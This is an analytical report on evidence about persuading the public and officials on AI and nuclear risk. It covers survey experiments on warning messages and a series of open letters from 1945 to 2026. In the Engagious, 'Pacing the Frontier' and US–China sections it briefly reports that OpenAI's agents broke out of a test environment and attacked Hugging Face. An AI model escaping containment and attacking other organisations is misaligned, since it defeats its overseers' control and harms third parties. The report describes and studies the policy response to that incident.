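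Organisers should usually plan for small effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on American election advertisements, with about 34,000 participants, and found that the average advertisement shifted voting intentions by less than one percentage point. People know less about engineered pathogens than about presidential candidates, so a leaflet on DNA may change their views more, but a campaign should not count on a shift of ten percentage points.

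A study that is too small will probably miss a real effect, and if it does find one, it will exaggerate it. With 400 people per group and a true effect of three points, chance typically moves the result by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the result is statistically significant only if it reaches about 6.9 points. Roughly one such study in seven would reach that threshold, and those that did so in the right direction would report an average effect of nearly nine points, about three times the true one. If campaigners publish only these successes, the published effects will all be exaggerated.

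### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about existential risk from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Each participant saw five items about catastrophe, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none.

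The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question in the third study, the average rose by 0.31, about 3% of the range, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

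The results on immediate harms were mixed. In the first study, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 on the same scale, which could easily have been due to chance. Its published p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. That makes a fall as large as the second study's unlikely, although the third study was not an exact replication, because its participants rated every outcome and those in the second rated only one.

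The evidence therefore leans against the claim that warnings distract ordinary readers from harms such as bias. Critics also worry that warnings distract governments, funders and journalists, and the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle whether they do. Ministers can act on fewer issues than readers can worry about, so a warning could displace a bill on biased hiring software even if voters stayed just as concerned about bias. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Campaigners would find that measure more useful than ratings, but the article concentrates on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

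### Arguments against the nuclear ban treaty

An experiment on nuclear weapons found much larger shifts. The US government has tried since 2017 to discredit the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although most Americans favour disarmament. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, asked 1,219 Americans about joining the treaty after some had read a message against it. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and reported the effect of each message.

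| Message | Change in support for joining, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Government: the ban is weakly enforced and hard to verify | −19.1 |
| Government: the country needs the weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| Opposition from a social group | −10.4 |
| Government: the ban would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true effect could easily be nine points higher or lower. The first two messages almost certainly reduced support, but the study cannot show which was stronger. The last message's effect falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Without any message, 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, so either of the first two messages would reduce support to below half.

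Daarstad and colleagues also report that the security argument lowered support for the treaty by 28 points among women and only 8 among men, and that men who read the argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty became more likely to support the ban. The second claim rests on a rise of 2.9 points among roughly 120 men per group, which could easily be due to chance. They found no serious coding errors, but they used the original data, so their check could not show whether a new sample would give the same result.

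Supporters of the treaty can learn from this that its popularity is fragile. Many people who said they supported it had probably never heard the objections. The messages had little effect on people's opposition to nuclear arms in general, so respondents seem to have doubted the treaty rather than its aim. But all four messages argued against the treaty. Herzog and colleagues did not test a reply from supporters, which might have won back some of the lost support.

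Another experiment shows that information can also make people more cautious about nuclear weapons. Koch and Wells (2021) gave Americans vivid details of what a nuclear attack would do, and support for using the weapons fell, on both moral and self-interested grounds. Support also fell when the scenario spelled out the risk of retaliation. Peace Science Digest summarises the work in *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022).

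### Asking the same people before and after

Some advocates save money by leaving out the comparison group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about existential risk, questioned people immediately before and after they read or watched a news item about AI and extinction. In the first round, in December 2022, it surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

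In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and rose most after an article in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down advanced AI development. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory also asked people to list three possible causes of extinction. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, compared with around 30% for two items from Fox News.

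These figures probably overstate the effect. People who have just read about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked what might cause extinction, whether or not the article persuaded them. The count also includes everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, so it would show an effect even if people were answering at random. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article. That figure, too, needs a comparison with people who did not read the article.

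The test is too small to show whether trusted outlets persuade more people, as the Observatory suggests. The Observatory points out that over 80% of participants trusted *The Economist* to some degree, while only about 58% trusted Fox News. But if all seven items had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have put about 19 points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was about 22. The items also differed in content. One Fox News item, for example, covered the White House's response to concerns about AI.

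The answers people gave before reading anything are more informative. The share who listed AI without prompting rose from 6.9% in the first round to 12.3% in the second, a 78% increase, although the Existential Risk Observatory's post gives it as 178%. The Observatory later explained that it counts "robots" or "computers" as AI, but not "technology". ChatGPT came out shortly before the first round, so news about it may explain the rise just as well as any campaign does.

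### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same method with a live audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

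Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", reported as the midpoints 50% and 70%. A few people crossing the 60% line can move the median by a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

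| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

A natural explanation of this pattern is that newcomers had the most to learn. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who felt they had learned a lot that evening may have described their earlier knowledge as slight. The fall among experts comes from two people. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% and had little room to rise further.

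Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it, which is very unlikely to be luck. Kestin and Soares conclude that such an event can shift perceptions of risk. The survey supports this only in part, because nobody answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people might have changed their answer because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or out of politeness to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The organisers could have tested this by randomly assigning half the audience to answer the questions at the start and the other half at the end.

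Even with a comparison group, the result would apply only to the kind of people who came. They chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. A newcomer who buys a ticket to hear an argument is probably easier to persuade than one who reads it in a leaflet. Forty people also filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they disliked the talk.

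### Which theme, and whose warning

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested eighteen messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

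That conclusion goes further than the method allows. People can pick a message as the most compelling without changing their minds or writing to a politician, and a theme can rank last and still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could sharply lower its score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The top-ranked theme may therefore be a poor choice for getting people to sign a petition.

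*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing company Engagious, describes groups of conservatives and liberals who recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both groups then took catastrophic risks more seriously, and many people were horrified.

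A real incident may well persuade sceptics better than a prediction, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script, gives no figures and had no comparison group. It found that people supported its six proposed policies, such as compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds in larger samples, campaigners may be able to ask for such rules without first convincing voters that AI could end humanity.

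No one seems to have published a controlled test of telling people that experts agree about the existential risk from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that, in messages about jobs and children, appeals to consensus did less well than plain statements of the danger. The best evidence comes from climate change. In a study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the message that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message did a lot to correct people's beliefs about what scientists think, but it raised their worry only slightly and did not directly increase support for public action.

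A consensus message would also be harder to write honestly for AI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median extinction risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so many of them consider extinction possible but far fewer consider it likely. Attempts to bring experts closer to agreement have shown little success so far. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who each read one of four texts chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. The experts' beliefs did not change significantly, but with about 28 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, such as a shift from 30% to 67% agreeing with a statement.

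### Whether an effect lasts and reaches a decision

Most of these researchers measured opinions within minutes or hours of the message, but a campaign may need the effect to last until a bill comes up months later. In 2006, researchers led by Alan Gerber helped a Texas governor's campaign randomise its television advertising and found strong effects on voting preferences that mostly disappeared within about a week. The effects of warnings about AI might last longer, because people have fewer settled opinions to return to, but surveys taken straight after reading can't show whether they do.

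In real campaigns, people also hear the other side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2010 that opposing messages tend to cancel out when people hear them together, and that when the messages are weeks apart, most people are swayed more by the one they heard last. An advocate for the nuclear ban who tested only her own leaflet would not learn how well it persuades people who also hear the government's argument that the ban is weakly enforced.

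The organisers of the DNA campaign could address both problems by using four groups. One would read their leaflet, another the industry's objections, a third both, and the last neither. To detect ten-point differences a month later, they would need about 400 people in each group to answer the follow-up survey. If a third of participants dropped out, they would have to recruit about 600 per group, or 2,400 in all.

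None of these designs shows whether officials would act on the results. Chugoku Shimbun's *75% of Japan's public backs TPNW, in poll by U.S. researchers* (2021) reports a survey by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons in which about 75% of respondents in Japan wanted their country to join the nuclear ban treaty. The government still opposed joining. Researchers can study how public opinion affects decision-makers by running experiments with officials. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and American and British officials considered scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. But the experiment measures only their answers to a questionnaire, which may differ from what they would do when facing voters or an enemy.

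### Which messages moved which answers

| Message | Answer that moved | Size of the shift | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about AI catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, from 1 to 5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | A random group that saw no headlines |
| News items on AI and extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | Estimated chance of extinction from AI | +4 to +11 percentage points in the 2023 round | The same people just before |
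| Talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | Estimated chance of extinction or severe loss of power | +6 percentage points on average | The same people before the event |
| Government criticism of the nuclear ban (Herzog and colleagues) | Support for joining the treaty | −8 to −19 percentage points | A random group that read no criticism |

Warnings about AI modestly raised people's ratings of the danger, and the two studies that seemed to show larger effects had no comparison group. The largest shifts in a randomised test came from practical objections to the nuclear ban treaty, which reduced support for it. The subjects and scales differ too much to show that objections are always stronger than warnings. But most respondents already supported the treaty before reading anything, so another warning about nuclear war would probably have added less support than a good answer on enforcement.

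## Open letters and signed statements

The names on an open letter usually matter more than its argument. A minister who would throw away a leaflet about human extinction may read the same text if three Nobel laureates have signed it. Letters also take little effort, since a few people can write one in a week and collect signatures by email. Scientists who feared nuclear weapons wrote them from the start, and campaigners and researchers worried about AI have published five well-known ones since 2015.

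### What a letter can do

A letter can show experts that they agree. Many people in a field may privately think it is moving too fast while assuming their colleagues disagree. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. Explaining why, he wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

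A letter can also make an opinion safe to state. Suppose 100 researchers are worried, but only five would say so alone, and the other 95 would speak only if at least 50 colleagues did. If they speak up one at a time, only the five do, and everyone concludes that hardly anybody is worried. An organiser who collects names in private and promises to publish only with more than 50 names can get all 100. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, did something similar in 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute gathered signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published its call for a pause.

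Officials can quote a letter to raise an alarming subject on someone else's authority. Signatories can also ask a specific body to take a specific action, which is the easiest kind of request to evaluate because advocates can check whether the body took it.

Organisers of open letters rarely get both a definite request and broad expert support. A demanding request gives officials something definite to do but puts off many possible signatories, while a statement that nearly every expert can accept may contain no request.

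### Eight letters

| Letter | Who signed | Addressee and request | What followed within a year | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | 70 scientists at the Chicago bomb laboratory | President Truman: do not use the bomb unless Japan knows the detailed terms of surrender and refuses them | The United States bombed two cities within a month | The first bomb test had just succeeded, and the army was planning an invasion |
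| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | 11 people, nearly all eminent scientists | Governments: admit that war cannot serve their aims. Scientists: meet to assess the danger | No government made the admission, and the scientists first met in 1957 | Hydrogen bomb tests, and the first East-West summit in ten years |
| Pauling's petition, January 1958 | 9,235 scientists from many countries | The United Nations and governments: agree to stop nuclear tests | All three nuclear powers stopped by November 1958, until 1961 | Public alarm about fallout |
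| AI research letter, January 2015 | Eventually thousands of researchers and others | AI researchers: work on making AI reliable and beneficial | Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research | Google had bought the AI company DeepMind |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people | AI laboratories: stop training the most powerful systems for six months | No laboratory paused, but governments did more about AI | The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
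| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Nobody in particular: treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Leaders quoted it, and Britain held a summit | As for the pause letter |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Researchers, politicians, clergy and celebrities | Nobody in particular: prohibit AI far more capable than people until it is safe and the public wants it | No leading AI country prohibited it | Companies were racing to build it |
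| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies | The US government: support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | By December, talks with China on incidents and testing | OpenAI's models had just attacked another company |

### The nuclear letters

Leo Szilard helped draft the letter about atomic bombs that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. He wrote his petition late in the war and had no way to deliver it himself, so he sent it through official channels to respect secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had it by 25 July 1945, the day the army issued the order to drop the bomb. He did not pass it to the secretary of war's office until 1 August. President Truman was at a conference in Germany and almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

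Even if Truman had read the petition, its wording left him room to use the bomb. On 26 July the Allies published terms of surrender, which Japan's government did not accept, so he could have claimed to have met the petition's condition. The signatories could have replied that the terms were vague about the emperor and did not mention the bomb. They could not make that case in public, because the army kept the petition secret for years.

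The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked scientists to meet and governments to declare that war had become useless. Scientists met at the first Pugwash conference, but no government made the declaration. The signatories could organise a meeting themselves once they had found a businessman to pay for it, but they had nothing to offer governments in exchange for a declaration.

Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, began collecting signatures against nuclear tests in May 1957. He delivered them to the United Nations the following January, and on 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain stopped that autumn. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. When Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that December, the chairman of the Nobel committee asked whether anyone believed the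 treaty would have been reached then without the scientists who had kept warning about tests.

Whether Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing helped bring about the 1963 test ban is harder to determine than he implied, because governments had other reasons to agree to one. In 1954, fallout from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing long before Pauling did. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests when it announced its halt in 1958, so it gave up little by stopping. President Eisenhower's own science advisers told him in April 1958 that a ban would serve American interests, and he proposed technical talks that month. The Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 gave both sides a further reason to agree.

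Pauling probably made it harder for officials to claim that scientists were relaxed about fallout. His opponents took him seriously enough that in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, which he refused to give. The demand is some evidence that the petition mattered politically, but not that it changed Eisenhower's or Khrushchev's mind.

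### The 2015 research letter

The Future of Life Institute published its first letter on AI in January 2015 after a private conference in Puerto Rico. Its signatories called for research on making AI systems do what people want, and attached a long list of suitable projects. Within days Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, promised the institute $10 million. By July it had awarded about $7 million of this to 37 research teams.

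No other letter in the table led so quickly to something so close to what the signatories wanted. But Musk had also attended the conference and might well have given the money without the letter. The letter's own contribution may have been to make the subject respectable among AI researchers, many of whom had thought of it as science fiction. Researchers could sign it without giving anything up or changing their work.

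### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should make them stop if they did not do so quickly. The institute reports more than 30,000 signatories. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000, perhaps because they included signatures the institute had not yet checked.

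No laboratory paused. Google was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, that May, and Musk, the best-known signatory, announced a new AI company in July. OpenAI came closest to seeming to comply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing on 16 May that it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he presented this as the company's own schedule and disagreed with the letter's framing. An evaluator who knew only that OpenAI had not started on GPT-5 could have wrongly credited the letter for the delay.

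Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories and received 37 replies. They spoke to 21 people, and the others filled in forms. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

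The signatories had other reasons for signing. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he expected them, rather than a thousand signatures, to make a difference. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, systems that nobody understands, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

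The study was coursework and has not been peer reviewed. People with unusual reasons for signing may have been more likely to reply, and the students made a special effort to contact signatories at MIT, where the institute's president, Max Tegmark, teaches. The students also held most interviews in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no company would pause, and people are more likely to say they never expected something after it has failed to happen. Even so, 37 people are enough to show that a signature can mean much less than agreement, so a politician who took the letter as proof that thousands of experts expected a catastrophe would have misread at least some of them.

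#### Claims at six and twelve months

If few signatories expected a pause, it may be unfair to judge the letter only by whether one happened. Its organisers soon began to judge it by other effects. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It lists later developments, including a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing widespread concern. The institute also published a statement by one signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who complained of a lot of talk and photo opportunities but "not enough action", and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

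At the time, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reached a similar verdict to the organisers'. It reported that they had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, because the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also noted that the goal had changed, with Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now speaking of "slowing down" AI through a British summit planned for November. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest in AI development, but the loss of credibility he described was a real problem, since the letter was asking developers to stop.

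In *The Pause Letter*, written a year after the letter itself, Aguirre (2024) conceded its main failure, which was that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but said that the technology had advanced faster than the rules. He does not show that the letter caused any of these successes.

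#### Separating the letter from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen weeks before the March 2023 letter and GPT-4 eight days before it, so a comparison of conditions before and after the letter can't separate its effects from those of the products. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Many people first used a chatbot during those months, so the rise is weak evidence of the letter's effect.

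Some of the official activity began too early for the letter to have caused it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, mentions a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights from 2022 and Chinese draft rules on generative AI from April 2023. The Chinese rules appeared less than three weeks after the letter, which is very little time to write rules from scratch. Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for a month from the end of March, a bigger interruption to an AI product than any laboratory made in response to the letter, but it gave privacy as its reason.

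Other officials responded to the letter directly. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, most of them working on the AI Act, published their own open letter. They shared some of the signatories' concerns but found parts of the text alarmist, and they asked for a world summit on very powerful AI. Senators discussed the proposed pause with Altman and Marcus at the May hearing. These responses are good evidence that the letter reached the political agenda, although the hearing would probably have taken place anyway, since senators mainly wanted to hear from the maker of ChatGPT.

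The link to actual decisions is weaker. Biden's order of October 2023 used a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report very large training runs. The letter's signatories had asked in general terms for oversight of powerful systems and large pools of computing power. But *TASRA* records that in April Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had recommended to a Senate committee that officials use the same law, and had suggested thresholds for chips and computation. The order looks much more like his testimony than like the letter. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, also told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

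The letter most likely changed what people felt able to discuss, and did so faster than ChatGPT alone would have. A chatbot that writes essays naturally leads to arguments about cheating and jobs. Without the letter, ChatGPT may not have led senators to ask, within six months of its release, whether companies should stop building bigger models.

### The extinction statement and the leaders who quoted it

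On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading academics. None of the three had signed the pause letter, but they could sign this statement because it required no action from them.

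National leaders began referring to the statement within days. At a meeting with Biden on 8 June, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the pioneers of AI had warned "last week" about the scale of the challenge, a remark that *TASRA* quotes. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement out in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. Sunak quoted it in full on 26 October, in a speech that also announced an institute to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. A week later he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park.

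This is unusually clear evidence that officials used a signed statement, but Sunak had been interested before it appeared. His government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. On 24 May he met the heads of the same three companies, and the official summary mentioned "existential threats". The statement did let him raise such threats in public without sounding eccentric. He may also have wanted a subject on which Britain could lead after leaving the European Union.

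He also used the quotation cautiously. In the October speech he told people not to lose sleep over extinction, noted that experts disagreed about it, and said he would not rush to regulate. A leader who accepts that a danger is a global priority can still decide what that requires. The companies liked the statement partly for this reason, and advocates who wanted binding rules got much less from it.

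### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. People with very different backgrounds and politics signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

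The statement did not say who should enact the ban, so no official had to answer it. Thirteen months later, President Trump was promising to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports. (SI is his administration's term for AI.) It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a ban on superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development. She was reacting to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, so her support cannot be credited to the 2025 statement. It does show that the ban had at least one supporter in Congress.

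### Employees ask for a way to slow down

Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in late July 2026. It warned that these companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. It said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that no one had the tools to slow everyone down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

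The letter had 1,171 signatures on about its second day and 1,293 when the Financial Express reported on it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people whose jobs do not involve research. Some of the 96% who did not sign may not have heard of the letter in its first two days, while others may have disagreed with it or feared for their jobs.

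Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter, and he explains well why so many people signed it. Signatories could support building brakes without yet deciding whether to use them, and did not have to endorse any particular view of extinction. The organisers also avoided the word "pause", which had become associated with 2023.

#### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost at once, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society could adapt. These statements were remarkable compared with the companies' reaction in 2023, but they required little of the companies, because the letter asked the government to act. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

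Altman also said in a podcast that OpenAI had partly halted some of its work. But he was responding to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed the week before the letter. Stopping to repair its own models is different from joining the industry-wide pacing that the signatories had in mind, though the incident may have made OpenAI's managers more willing to consider both.

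#### What the US government did

Some of the government's activity came before the letter. In June, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to let officials assess their models before release, with a framework due by 1 August. According to the Financial Express, he said after the Hugging Face attack that he was considering "controls" but did not want to restrict developers. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, pushed for AI containment rules in a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his push to the attack.

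Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came closest to meeting the signatories' request in September, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

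Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement.

None of these measures controls the pace of AI development. An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and shared testing methods could later help inspectors check a limit on training, but the two governments would first have to want such a limit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Trump was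 also still speaking against any "globalist" regulation, which is close to what the signatories wanted him to support.

The letter may have helped bring about the dialogue. More than 1,000 insiders, including the chief executive of a leading company, had told the government that they wanted international coordination, and two months later the government took a step towards it. Private notes from September in which an official named the letter as a reason would be strong evidence. Without such evidence, the Hugging Face attack explains the creation of an incident channel at least as well, since such channels are meant for events of that kind.

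### Which features went with later action

In two cases, Pauling's petition and the 2015 research letter, people did roughly what the signatories wanted within a year. The extinction statement could generously count as a third, because leaders started to treat the subject as a priority, at least in speeches and at a summit. The people who acted gave up little in all three cases. The nuclear powers halted tests when one had just finished a series and another's advisers favoured a ban, Musk funded research he already wanted, and Sunak and von der Leyen only had to quote a sentence.

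Szilard's petitioners and the organisers of the pause letter and the superintelligence statement asked for much more, because they wanted people in the middle of a war or a commercial race to hold back something those people thought would help them win. Their letters were quite specific about what should stop, but a well-drafted demand does not change what the other side stands to lose, and a letter brings no votes or money.

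The number of signatures may matter less than whether the signatories can carry out part of the request themselves, as the scientists of 1955 and the researchers of 2015 could. Eleven people signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which led to an organisation that still exists, while tens of thousands signed the pause letter, which did not stop any training runs. If the ability to act does matter more, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have an advantage they have only partly used, because they could design and test ways to verify a slowdown in their own companies while they wait for the government.

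Eight cases are too few to establish any of this. Suppose three of the eight letters succeeded, and some feature, such as requiring little sacrifice from the people who acted, also belongs to three. There are 56 ways to choose three letters from eight, so the feature has a 1 in 56 chance of matching the successes perfectly by luck. But there are many features to try, including length, timing, fame, tone and whether anyone signed from inside the industry. Someone who checks 20 independent features that each belong to three letters has about a 30% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

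The count of successes is debatable. A letter with a vague request is easier to call a success, because almost any later speech or meeting seems to fulfil it. Excluding the extinction statement for that reason leaves only two successes. The eight cases are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute organised three of them, Pauling signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto before he wrote his own petition, and people who wrote later letters had learned from the reception of earlier ones.

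All eight letters are also famous, so the sample leaves out those that nobody noticed. A researcher could do better by collecting every open letter on nuclear weapons or AI signed by at least, say, 100 scientists, and checking what happened to each request. If the Future of Life Institute privately expected hearings and a summit rather than a pause in March 2023, a dated note recording that expectation would have made the claims it made six months later much easier to believe.

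## Persuading and organising experts

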